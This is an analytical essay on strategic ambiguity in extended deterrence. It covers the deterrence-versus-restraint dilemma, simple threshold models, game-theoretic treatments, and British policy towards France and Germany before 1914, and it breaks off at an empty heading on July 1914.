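# Strategic ambiguity about outside intervention and its effect on risk-taking in deterrence and in races

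## What it means to leave outside intervention uncertain

Strategic ambiguity means deliberately leaving others unsure whether, when or how one will intervene. Governments use it in disputes between two other states, usually to prevent a war without committing themselves to fight in one. A state that fears a stronger one might intervene against it has a reason to hold back, while a state that hopes for the stronger one's help has a reason to take more risks. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether this uncertainty prevents wars or helps cause them. The same question arises in races, where rivals gain by being first (to a more capable AI system, for example) and a government or another state might intervene.

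An early case shows the three roles. In 1879 Germany signed a defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary, which was in dispute with Russia over the Balkans. As Zagare and Kilgour (2006), in *The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence*, tell it, the Germans wanted to dissuade Russia from a challenge and also to nudge the Austrians towards a settlement. It worked, and by 1881 all three empires belonged to the Three Emperors' League. Russia was the challenger, the rival that wants to change the existing situation by demand or by force. Austria-Hungary was the protégé, the rival that the outside power might defend. Germany was the outside power: a state or body that is not one of the two rivals but could enter their contest. (Much of the literature says "defender" or "third party".)

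### Why a promise to fight for others is hard to believe

Towards Russia, Germany was practising extended deterrence, which means preventing an attack on another state by threatening to defend it. Direct deterrence, the threat to resist an attack on one's own territory, is much easier. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observes that nobody seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, whereas he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France. A country under attack has little to decide. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had needed to check whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a policy decision, which a government can always reconsider.

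An outside power can usually stay out of a conflict and be safe. To be deterred, a challenger therefore has to believe that power will accept heavy losses it could have avoided. During the Cold War, some people questioned whether the United States would sacrifice New York or Washington to defend Paris or Bonn. Zagare and Kilgour cite work by the political scientist Vesna Danilovic indicating that almost all wars between major powers have followed a breakdown of this kind of deterrence, called extended deterrence.

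Schelling's remedy was for the outside power to remove its own option of backing out. The 7,000 or so American soldiers in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it hard for any American government to let the matter drop. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) makes a related argument about where the United States stations its forces. Troops on an ally's soil signal that the commitment is real. Forces kept nearby can still intervene, but they leave others less sure of what the United States intends, so a government can create doubt through its deployments alone.

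### The deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma

Even if the challenger would believe a firm promise of help, the outside power may have reason not to make one, because the promise also affects the protégé. A protégé that is certain of help may refuse a compromise it would otherwise have taken, or may provoke the challenger in the hope of winning territory. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one expects someone else to bear part of the cost. Benson's *Constructing International Security* makes it central to explaining why states write the alliances they do. In 1977, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing gave the resulting problem its usual name, the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma. A firmer promise does more to deter the challenger but also emboldens the protégé more.

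Germany's later dealings with Austria-Hungary cover most of the possibilities. In the Bosnian crisis of 1908–1909, German leaders backed the Austrian annexation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, partly because they feared that Austria would otherwise tilt towards Britain and France. In the Balkan crisis of 1913 they withheld support, and Austria gave way. In 1914 they gave Austria the "blank check", which left it with much less reason to seek a political settlement with Serbia. Zagare and Kilgour treat the blank check as a case of too much credibility, and the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France failed to stand up to Hitler, as a case of too little.

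Fears of abandonment and entrapment drive bargaining between allies, and Snyder (1984) built his analysis on them in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. He credits the pair of terms to Michael Mandelbaum. Abandonment is an ally's failure to honour its obligation. Entrapment happens when an ally drags its partner into a war over a quarrel the partner does not share. In the three-party setting, the protégé mostly fears abandonment and the outside power mostly fears entrapment, although the Bosnian crisis shows that an outside power can also worry about losing its ally. Snyder noticed that a state deters an opponent by threatening to use force and restrains an ally by threatening to withhold it. The outside power cannot easily maximise its leverage over both, because a vague commitment gives it more leverage over its ally and an explicit one gives it more over the opponent.

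The outside power can make its promise of help conditional on the protégé not starting the fight, as governments often do in treaties. This condition is useful only where one can tell who started the fight, which is difficult along a border with constant skirmishing. The outside power can also promise strictly limited help, but Benson doubts that anyone would believe it, since a state that has entered a war has strong reasons to win it. A third option is to tell the two rivals different things, so that the challenger expects intervention and the protégé expects to fight alone. Snyder saw that this is hard to keep up because diplomatic channels leak. Benson adds that both rivals understand the outside power's predicament and may discount whatever it tells them.

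The remaining option is to say openly that one might or might not intervene. Zagare and Kilgour call the probabilistic version a straddle strategy, in which the outside power supports its protégé with a probability high enough to worry the challenger and low enough to worry the protégé. Whether such a probability exists depends on what each side stands to gain and lose, which is a question for formal models. Snyder was wary even of the informal version, because the straddling government has to restrain its ally without alienating it and deter its opponent without provoking it, using deliberately vague messages that either side may misread. He thought a straddle could turn out better than a consistent policy of firmness or conciliation, but could also turn out worse than both.

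The dilemma is most severe, on Benson's account, when the outside power is very strong and wants a different settlement from its protégé. A stronger power's help is worth more to the protégé and so distorts its behaviour more. When the two want the same settlement, the outside power has little to fear from a bolder protégé.

### Where the doubt comes from, and what it is about

People use the word "ambiguity" for three situations that look alike to a challenger but have little else in common. One is a deliberate policy. In a 1954 article, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles proposed that the United States should not let an enemy know in advance when, where and how it would react to aggression. American policy on Taiwan is the best-known current example.

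Strategic ambiguity is deliberate, unlike mixed signals that nobody planned. In the last years of the Chinese civil war, the Truman administration gave the Nationalists half-hearted financial support because it wanted to drop a side that was about to lose but also to placate the Nationalists' friends in Washington. Benson, who takes the case from Thomas Christensen, warns against mistaking the result for a deliberate strategy to restrain both Chinese parties. Divided opinion at home may also partly explain why Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, was vague in July 1914.

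Intervention can also be uncertain because the outside government has not decided what it would do. Schelling gives the example of India. In October 1962, anyone asked what the United States would do if China set out to destroy the Indian army could only have offered a forecast, because American officials had probably never worked the question through. India had no defence treaty with the United States, but Schelling came to think that the Americans might be almost as committed to defending it against a really large attack as if there had been one. He concluded that a commitment is "not so much a policy as a prediction".

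These differences matter when using history as evidence. If a government's policy was muddled or undecided, the war or peace that followed is only weak evidence about how well deliberate ambiguity works. Much of the argument over particular crises is about which of the three situations the outside power was in.

Challengers can also be uncertain about different things. Benson describes a security promise as having a condition, which triggers it, and an obligation, which follows. A challenger may doubt whether the outside power will act at all, or only be unsure which acts would bring it in or how much it would then do. Schelling used Berlin to illustrate the last two. The Western powers had committed themselves firmly to the western sectors but only loosely to the integrity of the whole city, which let them choose the lenient reading of their obligation when the Berlin Wall went up. They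 would almost certainly have resisted an attack on West Berlin itself, but no one could say where the fighting would end. A red line, an act that a government has publicly said it will answer, removes doubt about the trigger but can leave the other doubts in place. In October 1962 President Kennedy declared that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union, which made the trigger clear but left the meaning of "full" uncertain.

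Schelling thought that ambiguity could weaken or strengthen a threat, depending on what was left in doubt. A loophole in the conditions that trigger intervention encourages the challenger to expect that the outside power will use it. Doubt about how far a war would go may strengthen the threat, since neither side can count on keeping the fighting small.

Strategic ambiguity also covers doubt about a state's own weapons, as in Israel's refusal to say whether it has nuclear arms. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a small power that refuses inspections so that a big power cannot tell whether it is armed. In both cases, a potential attacker is unsure what its target can do, which is a separate question from whether anyone else will help the target.

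### Clear promises, calculated doubt, or neither

The older and more widely held view is that clear promises prevent wars. Its supporters point to the weak commitments to Czechoslovakia and Poland before 1939, and often to Britain in 1914 and the United States before the invasion of Kuwait. They reason that an outside power that meant to fight would gain by making that unmistakable, so a challenger who hears anything less concludes that it does not mean to. Some applied work takes this view too. NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018) summarizes a talk in which Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, grouped twelve variables that govern deterrence under three questions. One was whether the defender is explicit about what it wants to prevent and what it would do in response. NSI's *What Deters and Why in Taiwan, Korea, and the Gray Zone* (2021) reports that he later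 told a panel that clear and consistent messages can often stop an aggressor before any fighting starts, if the aggressor finds them credible.

Benson answers that this reasoning leaves out the protégé. A half-promise looks irrational if the challenger is its only audience. But if a firm promise would make the protégé reckless, an outside power that fully intends to help has a reason to sound unsure. The challenger knows this, so it can no longer take vagueness as a sign of weakness. This seems right, but it shows only that deliberate ambiguity can make sense. Whether it does in a given case depends on how reckless a firm promise would have made the protégé.

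Timothy Crawford took the case for doubt further in a 2003 book on what he called pivotal deterrence, where an outside power prevents war by keeping both rivals unsure what it will do. According to Knopf's (2006) review of *Pivotal Deterrence*, a rival that won't fight without the outside power's help will hold back if it thinks that power may stay neutral, while one willing to fight alone will hold back only if it thinks the power may join the other side. Crawford counts two of his four detailed cases as successes: Bismarck's efforts to keep Austria and Russia from war in the 1870s, and American efforts to keep Greece and Turkey from war over Cyprus in the 1960s. He also found that the method can backfire, because each rival may try to manoeuvre the other into escalating first and taking the blame.

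Crawford argues that pivotal deterrence tends to fail when either rival can find another useful ally. Zagare and Kilgour disagree in part. They argue that a protégé that can credibly threaten to leave gives the outside power a reason to stand by it, and that a challenger who sees this has more reason to take the outside power's threat to intervene seriously. Knopf admired Crawford's book but thought it was still an open question when clarity or ambiguity works better.

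Other researchers suspect that both camps overstate the importance of wording. Huth and Russett (1984), in *What Makes Deterrence Work?*, tested extended deterrence on 54 cases between 1900 and 1980. Success was associated with close economic and political ties between defender and protégé and with a favourable local military balance, but not systematically with having an alliance. Danilovic (2001), in *The Sources of Threat Credibility in Extended Deterrence*, found for the major powers between 1895 and 1985 that a defender's interests in the region strongly affected whether crises arose and how they ended. Defense Priorities, a think tank that wants the United States to leave some of its commitments, concludes that a promise loses credibility when the protégé's fate is not vital to the state making it.

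These findings do not settle the question of wording, because a yes-or-no measure of alliance does not distinguish firm pledges from vague ones. Benson makes this complaint about much of the earlier research. There is also a selection problem. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* reanalysed Huth and Russett's data in light of a model of crisis bargaining. When a defender plainly cares about the protégé, cautious challengers never start a crisis, and those who do are the hardest to make back down. Strong interests can therefore appear alongside failed threats even though they kept most crises from starting.

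Scholars disagree about how often deterrent threats have succeeded. Huth and Russett judged that they had worked in 34 of 58 crises, as Fearon (2002) recounts, while Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of those cases as deterrence encounters and saw success in two at most. Both pairs used the same definition, which requires that an attacker was considering an attack and that a third party had committed itself to the defence. Applying it means judging what a government intended to do before it was threatened, which is seldom clear from the documents.

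## How uncertainty about intervention changes the risks each side takes

A little arithmetic shows when a straddle strategy can restrain both rivals and when it can't.

### The two thresholds

Let p be the probability that the outside power intervenes. Relative to the status quo, a challenger that attacks gains G if the outside power stays out and loses L if it intervenes. The challenger's expected gain is (1 − p)G − pL, which is positive when p is below G/(G + L). The protégé can also gamble, for example by raiding across the border or refusing a settlement in the hope of a better one. It gains B if the outside power rescues it and loses C if not. Its expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is above C/(B + C).

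In an invented example where G is 40 and L is 60, the challenger attacks whenever p is below 0.4. If B is 30 and C is 70, the protégé provokes whenever p is above 0.7. Any probability between 0.4 and 0.7 therefore restrains both. At p = 0.5, an attack is worth −10 on average and a provocation −20. A firm promise to intervene (p = 1) would make the provocation worth 30, and a flat refusal (p = 0) would make the attack worth 40.

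If the challenger wants the territory much more, so that G is 180, no probability restrains both sides. The challenger now attacks whenever p is below 0.75, while the protégé still provokes whenever p is above 0.7, so both gamble between 0.7 and 0.75. At p = 0.72, the attack is worth about 7 and the provocation 2. An outside power in this position would do better with either clear policy, since each tempts only one rival.

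A workable range exists when the product of the two possible gains, G × B, is smaller than the product of the two possible losses, L × C. With the other numbers unchanged, the range closes once G reaches 140. The outside power might try to widen it by threatening to intervene with more force, which raises L. But a stronger outside power usually lets the protégé win more too, which raises B. If L and B both double, the range of 0.4 to 0.7 becomes roughly 0.25 to 0.54. A very strong outside power may therefore have to sound less committed than a weaker one, which fits Benson's view that moral hazard is worst when the outside power is strong.

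This arithmetic leaves a lot out. It assumes that each rival treats the other's behavior as fixed and that neither minds risk for its own sake. The outside power also has to guess all four numbers, and even a wide range is little use to a government that doesn't know where the range lies.

The rivals act on what they believe p to be, and they may be wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, in the middle of the original range, but the challenger believes it is 0.3 and the protégé believes it is 0.8. Each then thinks its gamble is worth 10, and both take it, although the true values are −10 for the challenger and −20 for the protégé. A vague policy allows this because each side can find some reason in it to expect what it wants.

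*Ambiguity Causes Conflict*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, goes further and attributes most tests of commitments to disagreement about how credible they are. Nobody tests the US Federal Reserve's commitment to fight hyperinflation, because nobody doubts it. But disagreement can also discourage risk-taking. If the challenger put the chance of intervention at 0.8 and the protégé put it at 0.3, both would hold back, even with G at 180. The effect of doubt therefore depends on whether it makes each side hopeful or fearful.

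### Whether a loophole gives the outside power away

So far p has been a given number, but an outside power has to produce it somehow. Thomas Schelling's best-known suggestion was the "threat that leaves something to chance", which War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, traces to a paper he wrote for RAND in 1959. A government takes a step after which events might slip out of its control, rather than threatening to start a nuclear war on purpose, which few would believe. The challenger then has to consider that disaster could happen without anyone choosing it. Schelling saw limited war the same way, and *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* quotes him as saying that its main consequence is "to raise the risk of larger war".

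An outside power that won't say whether it will fight still controls that decision, so strategic ambiguity about intervention doesn't leave anything to chance in Schelling's sense. Schelling was much less keen on this kind of ambiguity than on threats that do leave something to chance. He wrote in 1960 that visible loopholes "weaken the visible commitment and hence reduce the credibility of the threat", citing the vague American position on Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast.

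James Fearon's 1997 model of signalling gives a formal reason for the worry. A government can show that it means to fight by spending resources in advance, for example to move troops, or by tying its hands with a pledge that would be damaging to break. If it is willing to fight, it can send a signal just strong enough that an unwilling government would not imitate it. A challenger that sees a weaker signal concludes that the government is unwilling. The model therefore predicts that governments will not send half-hearted signals. Fearon knew that they often do, and he called this a puzzle.

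Benson again replies that both men left out moral hazard. A reckless protégé can keep vagueness from looking like weakness. Suppose the challenger thinks the probability that an outside power is willing to fight is 0.55. If willing and unwilling governments both stay vague, the challenger learns nothing and its estimate stays at 0.55, within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 where both rivals hold back. A willing government could raise the estimate to 1 by declaring its willingness, but then the protégé would provoke the challenger. Without a protégé to worry about, a willing government would lose nothing by speaking and might deter a challenger more eager than it had expected, so the challenger would start to see silence as a sign of unwillingness.

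Benson's reply works only if intervention already seems likely enough to deter the challenger but not so likely that the protégé becomes reckless. If the challenger sees only a 30 percent chance that the outside power is willing to intervene, staying vague leaves that estimate unchanged and the challenger attacks. The outside power can raise the estimate by speaking clearly, but this makes the protégé reckless. Vagueness can preserve useful doubt but can't create it, unless unwilling governments usually say openly that they will stay out.

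Defenders may also have better ways to signal than Fearon allowed. In the model of *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), which builds on his, a defender stays free to fight or back down but commits beforehand to the costly signals it will send, through laws, plans drawn up in advance or automated algorithms. This leaves the defender better off and makes war less likely. The model also shows that a greater ability to tie its own hands can leave a defender worse off. Because the model has no reckless protégé, this result is a separate reason to doubt that the firmest available pledge is always the best.

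Benson proposes treating ambiguity as a public promise, made before any crisis, to intervene with a certain probability, rather than relying on signalling tricks. To make that promise as believable as an unconditional one, the outside power has to hand the decision to something it doesn't control. If it wanted a 25 percent chance of intervening, Benson suggests, it could promise to do so if two randomly chosen world leaders were both taller than a third. No treaty contains a condition like that, but he points out that many alliances leave the final decision to an outside body whose verdict nobody knows when the treaty is signed.

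Delegating the decision to a council has its own trade-offs. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø 2026) studies coalitions whose members own their deterrent jointly and need a rule for deciding when to retaliate. The choice of rule affects both how credible the deterrent is and how likely the coalition is to escalate by mistake. Delegation makes the outcome uncertain, but the outside power can't set p at 0.55 and keep it there, as it could with a lottery, because council members have interests and both rivals can lobby them.

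### When the outside power decides only after the demand

If an outside power can't bind itself in advance, it will do whatever suits it once a crisis has begun. Zagare and Kilgour's Tripartite Crisis Game models this situation. The challenger moves first and either makes a demand or leaves things alone. If it makes a demand, the protégé either concedes or holds firm. If the protégé holds firm, the outside power decides whether to support it. Without support, the protégé has to give the challenger what it wants, but it can then either stay with the outside power or realign, which means breaking off the relationship. If the outside power gives support, the challenger either backs down or presses on, and pressing on means war.

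Two things are uncertain. The challenger may be determined, which means that it would rather fight than back down, or hesitant, which means the reverse. The protégé may be disloyal, in which case it realigns if the outside power abandons it, or loyal, in which case it stays. Everybody knows that the outside power is "staunch". It would rather fight than lose the protégé altogether, but it would rather abandon a protégé that is going to stay than fight. Zagare and Kilgour gave each outcome a value:

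| Outcome | Challenger | Protégé | Outside power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demand | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Protégé concedes at once | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| No support, protégé stays | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| No support, protégé realigns | 8 | 1 if disloyal, −1 if loyal | 0 |
| Support, challenger backs down | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Support, challenger presses on (war) | 1 if determined, −1 if hesitant | 4 | 1 |

The game has nine equilibria, sets of strategies and beliefs from which no player would gain by departing. Zagare and Kilgour consider the beliefs behind four of them plausible. Which of the four applies depends mostly on how credible the protégé's threat to realign is, meaning how likely the protégé is to be disloyal.

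When that probability is 1/2 or more, deterrence is certain. Surprisingly, then, a protégé is safest when its protector can't count on its loyalty. Even in the outside power's worst case, where the challenger is determined and support means war, support is worth 1. Standing aside is worth 2 if the protégé stays and 0 if it leaves, which averages 1 when the two are equally likely. If leaving is more likely, support is the better choice. The protégé knows this and holds firm. The challenger therefore never makes a demand, because it would get at most 1 instead of the 4 it already has.

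With Zagare and Kilgour's numbers, what they call the Separating Equilibrium covers only a narrow band, from 6/13 (about 0.46) up to 1/2. In this band, determined challengers always make demands and hesitant ones never do, so a demand shows that the challenger is determined. A disloyal protégé holds firm, a loyal one sometimes does, and the outside power gives support half the time.

When the threat to realign is less credible than that, crises become common. In the Weak Crisis Equilibrium, a hesitant challenger sometimes makes a demand to see whether the others will give way, and in the Strong Crisis Equilibrium it always does. The strong equilibrium arises only when the others think the challenger is very probably determined (a probability above 6/7 with these numbers) and the protégé very probably loyal. A hesitant challenger can then benefit from being mistaken for a determined one. If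 the challenger has a 0.9 probability of being determined, the outside power gives support only about 45 percent of the time.

In all three of these equilibria, the outside power straddles and a determined challenger goes ahead anyway. Because the outside power decides late, it can't choose the probability of support that would deter the challenger. In the Separating Equilibrium, the probability of support is 50 percent, which leaves a loyal protégé indifferent between conceding, worth 2, and holding firm, worth 4 with support and 0 without. A determined challenger that meets resistance gets 1 if support comes and 7 on average if it doesn't, so it would prefer to have left things alone only if support were more than 50 percent likely.

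Both thresholds are therefore 50 percent, so the workable range has no width. At that point, a demand that meets resistance is worth 4 to the challenger, the same as making no demand, and a demand that meets a concession is worth 10. Since a loyal protégé sometimes concedes, a determined challenger always expects to do better by making a demand.

A determined challenger may gain only slightly by making a demand in the face of a straddle. If the protégé's threat to realign has a credibility of 0.48, the demand is worth 4.24 to the challenger, compared with 4 for leaving things alone. Zagare and Kilgour's claim that a straddle always fails against such a challenger, which they apply to Germany in 1914, looks sensitive to their choice of numbers, though they thought that choice would not materially affect their conclusions. If war were worth 0.4 to the challenger instead of 1, it would still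 rather fight than back down, but the same demand would be worth only 3.95, so the same straddle would deter it. Being determined only means preferring war to backing down, so a determined challenger can still be quite content with the status quo. The claim is safest for challengers that don't find war much worse than the status quo.

Benson instead objects that the game leaves out cases where the protégé has nowhere else to go, and he counts Taiwan among them. The outside power in the game straddles only because it fears that the protégé might leave and doesn't know whether it would. The game also lets the protégé only answer demands, so "restraint" here means conceding once a crisis has begun. It therefore doesn't capture the danger that a firm promise will lead the protégé to provoke a crisis.

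### Odds that nobody can put a number on

A challenger might also have no idea what p is. Economists distinguish gambles with known odds from those with unknown odds, and use the word "ambiguity" only for the second kind. Daniel Ellsberg made the distinction famous with a thought experiment in which one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to bet on, and no single estimate of what is in the second urn can justify that. *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles* (Whelan, 2025) states the general finding that people prefer gambles whose probabilities they know.

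Unknown odds of intervention can make both opponents more cautious at the same time. Stanca and Porcellacchia (2023), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment*, model a great power deciding whether to protect a smaller state against another great power, with the United States, Taiwan and China as their example. In the model, neutrality invites an attack, and a promise of protection leads the smaller state to spend less on its own defence. They find that ambiguity in Ellsberg's sense, where the odds are unknown, deters best. China holds back as if US intervention were certain, while Taiwan prepares as if no help would come.

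For this to happen, each side has to dislike unknown odds so much that it plans for its own worst case, which economists call max-min preferences. In the invented example with G at 180, suppose the rivals know only that p is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The challenger's worst case is 0.9, which makes its attack worth −36 to it, and the protégé's is 0.1, which makes its provocation worth −60. Both hold back, even though no single probability known to both would have restrained them both.

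Worst-case thinking is a strong assumption to make about governments. An optimistic challenger would use 0.1 and an optimistic protégé would use 0.9, and both would gamble, just as they did when their beliefs differed. The governments that outside powers most want to deter may well be the ones least inclined to plan for the worst. In a laboratory experiment, *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales, Brañas and colleagues had 1,500 people in Spain play a game in which a group succeeds only if its members contribute enough. Max-min preferences implied that people would contribute more when the odds were unknown, but on average it made no difference. The game is very different from a military crisis, but the result suggests that a theory shouldn't take worst-case thinking for granted.

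Stanca and Porcellacchia also find that only an outside power well ahead of its competitor can use this strategy. Once the competitor is nearly as strong, it can offer the protégé guarantees of its own. The outside power then makes a firm commitment, giving up some deterrence to keep the protégé from changing sides. Zagare and Kilgour's game supports a similar conclusion.

### When a bolder protégé keeps the peace

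Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, argue that a protégé's boldness can prevent a war, whereas all of the preceding arguments treat it as a drawback. Their protégé is one of two states that might face the same challenger and have promised each other aid. The challenger decides whether to threaten one of them, and that state then either gives up what the challenger wants or fights. The aid works like insurance. In the basic version of the model, it doesn't make the state stronger but reduces what it loses by fighting, so the state fights in some cases where it would otherwise give in. The challenger doesn't know how bad the state would find a war.

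Suppose a challenger gains 0.6 if the state gives in to a threat and loses 0.1 if they go to war, and that without aid the state would fight 30 percent of the time. A threat is then worth 0.39 to the challenger on average, so the challenger makes it. Now suppose an ally promises aid, and each 0.1 of aid makes the state 10 percentage points more likely to fight. With 0.6 of aid, the state would fight 90 percent of the time and a threat would be worth −0.03, so the challenger doesn't make one. The ally never has to provide the aid, because no war takes place. Benson and colleagues call the saving a "deterrence surplus", which the allies can divide between them.

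An intermediate level of aid can be more dangerous than none. With aid of 0.5, the state fights 80 percent of the time, but a threat is still worth 0.04 to the challenger. The challenger therefore makes the threat, and 80 percent of crises end in war, compared with 30 percent when there was no aid. Benson and colleagues assume that allies keep their promises, but doubt would have much the same effect as reducing the aid. A state that expects its ally to keep a promise of 0.6 with a probability of five in six will behave roughly as if the promise were 0.5, so in this example a one-in-six doubt is enough to turn a peaceful arrangement into the most dangerous one.

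All this assumes that a war would leave the challenger worse off. If it would gain from fighting even a state certain to resist, no amount of this kind of aid will deter it, and the aid only produces more wars. Benson and colleagues call states in that position "small" targets and those whose alliances can change the challenger's mind "large" ones. They conclude that two small states would not sign an alliance of this kind, though they might if fighting together raised their chances of winning enough to outweigh what they would lose by it.

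The Franco-Russian alliance of 1893 resembles a mixed case. Russia thought the mere existence of the alliance would keep Germany from attacking it. Neither government thought the alliance's existence would protect France as well, and the Russians feared being drawn into a war over Alsace-Lorraine. The terms nevertheless favoured France. On this account, Russia promised troops in exchange for security that it could get only through the alliance, and it had to promise a lot because France was in more danger.

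The disagreement with Snyder and with Benson's own book is partly about what an emboldened protégé can do. In this model it can only resist threats. If it can also raid, annex or declare independence, a firm promise may start the crisis it was meant to prevent. A firm promise therefore seems safest where the protégé is content with what it has and can do little except defend it. Benson and colleagues endorse the political scientist Robert Rauchhaus's criticism that scholars often blame moral hazard for wars without explaining why the adversary did not back down once the protégé became bolder. The same criticism applies to the simple threshold arithmetic, which treats the protégé's provocation as though the challenger had no chance to give way.

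### Asking for less

A challenger can also try to take less. The political scientist Suzanne Werner argued in 2000 that attackers limit their aims to keep outsiders out, since an outside power is less likely to fight over a small loss than a large one. In the first example, taking everything was worth 40 if the outside power stayed out, and at p = 0.5 the attack lost value on average. Suppose the challenger takes only a quarter, worth 10, and the probability of intervention drops to 0.1. If it would still lose 60 from intervention, the smaller attack is worth 3 on average, and it goes ahead. Taking less doesn't always help the challenger, because a smaller prize also justifies less risk. For a prize of 10, the attack is worthwhile only if the probability of intervention is below one in seven.

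In the models in Benson's chapter *A Theory of Commitment Design* (2012), an outside power chooses what kind of commitment to make before two rivals start bargaining, and decides how much help to give only if the bargaining fails. One advantage of ambiguity in these models is that rivals who are unsure whether the outside power will intervene have reason to moderate their demands. They also tend to reach settlements that the outside power prefers.

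The protégé may see it differently, especially if the challenger later tries to take more. If the challenger takes the same territory in four steps, each with a 10 percent risk of intervention, the overall risk is about one in three, compared with one in two for taking it all at once. To prevent this, the outside power has to leave the challenger unsure whether it would respond to small encroachments too. With these numbers, slightly more than a one-in-seven chance of a response to each step would make the four steps as risky as taking the territory all at once.

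## Britain before 1914 and in the July crisis

Zagare and Kilgour apply their model to British policy before the First World War. Britain wanted to keep Germany from attacking France and also to keep France from provoking Germany, so it promised neither to fight nor to stay out. In the model's terms, Germany was the challenger, France the protégé and Britain the outside power. In the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, however, Germany was an outside power, and it firmly promised to support Austria-Hungary. The summer of 1914 allows a rough comparison between a vague commitment and a firm one.

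### A promise to neither side

In 1904 Britain and France signed a convention that settled their colonial disputes. In 1907 Britain reached a similar agreement with Russia over their rivalry in Asia. These agreements were known as ententes, or understandings, and neither obliged Britain to fight. Sir Edward Grey, who became foreign secretary at the end of 1905, inherited the French agreement and negotiated the Russian one. He thought that quarrels with both countries had made Britain depend on German support, and that Germany had demanded concessions in return.

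During the first Moroccan crisis, when Germany challenged France over control of Morocco, the French ambassador formally asked Grey whether Britain would support France in a war with Germany. Grey promised benevolent neutrality and hinted that British opinion would strongly favour France if France had not started the war. In January 1906 he also allowed British and French officers to go on discussing military plans, on the understanding that the talks were not binding. He told Berlin that Britain did not want to make trouble but would find it impossible to stay neutral if Germany attacked France.

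Otte, in *Postponing the Evil Day*, calls Grey's policy "constructive ambiguity". France had to show restraint to keep British support, and Germany to keep Britain out. Grey refused to promise support in advance because that would turn the entente into an alliance. But he also worried that if he said too little, France might feel deserted and give in to Germany. The colonial settlement of 1904 might then collapse, along with Britain's position in Egypt.

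The policy seemed to work for some years. Germany backed down over Morocco in 1905–06 and again in 1911, and the historian Donald Kagan attributes the second outcome to Grey's restraint of France and firmness towards Germany. Zagare and Kilgour accept these as successes but point out that the policy had not stopped Germany from starting either crisis.

In 1912 Germany tried to remove the doubt about British intervention. In February Lord Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to explore an agreement that would slow the naval race. The Germans wanted Britain to promise neutrality in any continental war. Grey refused, and he left the word "neutrality" out of the formula he offered instead, in case it raised expectations. In Otte's view, a neutrality pledge would have amounted to a blank cheque for Germany. In March Grey told his ambassador in Berlin that Britain was free to choose,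 but that it might not be able to stay out if Germany set out to crush France, because staying out would mean having to fight later. In April he said that Britain could not bind itself to go to war alongside France "under all circumstances", and would certainly not promise Germany that it would not help France.

Accounts differ on whether Britain was still as free as Grey claimed. In November 1912 the British and French governments exchanged notes on a division of naval work, with the Royal Navy concentrating in home waters and the French fleet in the Mediterranean. French diplomats argued that this gave Britain a moral duty to France. Otte rejects this, partly because the Admiralty went on planning for the Mediterranean without relying on France. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, quotes the opposite judgement from Lord Loreburn, a former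 Liberal minister. Loreburn wrote in 1919 that Grey and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had put Britain in a position where they could not refuse to fight for France, though they denied it to Parliament "and probably even to themselves". If Loreburn was right, years of cooperation had removed much of the freedom that the policy was meant to preserve.

### The warning of December 1912

Britain stated its position to Germany fairly plainly in December 1912. Serbia, victorious in the First Balkan War, wanted a corridor to the Adriatic, and Austria refused to accept it. On 2 December the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told the German parliament that Germany would stand by Austria. The French asked London what it would do if the dispute grew into a general war. On 3 December Haldane, speaking for Grey, told Prince Lichnowsky, the new German ambassador, that Britain was hardly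 likely to remain a passive observer and could "under no circumstances tolerate the crushing of the French".

In a 2014 roundtable between Levy, Mulligan and colleagues, John Röhl, a biographer of Kaiser Wilhelm II, argued that this warning stopped a war. On 8 December the Kaiser met his senior generals and admirals, and they withdrew the support that Germany had already promised to Vienna. Three days later Austria gave up the idea of attacking Serbia. Thomas Otte was sceptical, because Bethmann had not attended the meeting and dismissed it as the Kaiser "playing war again", and no systematic preparation for war followed. Röhl replied that Bethmann himself had told the South German prime ministers on 28 November that Germany would back Austria, so there was a real policy to retreat from.

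If Röhl is right, this is the best evidence that a plain British warning could work. The warning reached Berlin before Austria had attacked anyone, and Britain gave it without promising France anything. But the Germans at the meeting also decided to enlarge the army and to delay a confrontation with Britain until their largest battleships could pass through the Kiel Canal, which became possible in July 1914. The warning may therefore have postponed a war and encouraged Germany to prepare for it. Fritz Fischer, the German historian whose work in the 1960s blamed the war mainly on Germany, used the same episode to argue that British vagueness cannot explain the outbreak of war in 1914, because Berlin had known since 1912 that Britain would side with France and went ahead anyway.

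By 1914 relations between Britain and Germany had improved. The naval race was over in practice, and in June the two governments settled their disputes in the Near East. Grey wrote in January that the best course was to let things go on "without any new declaration of policy".

### What each capital believed about Britain in July 1914

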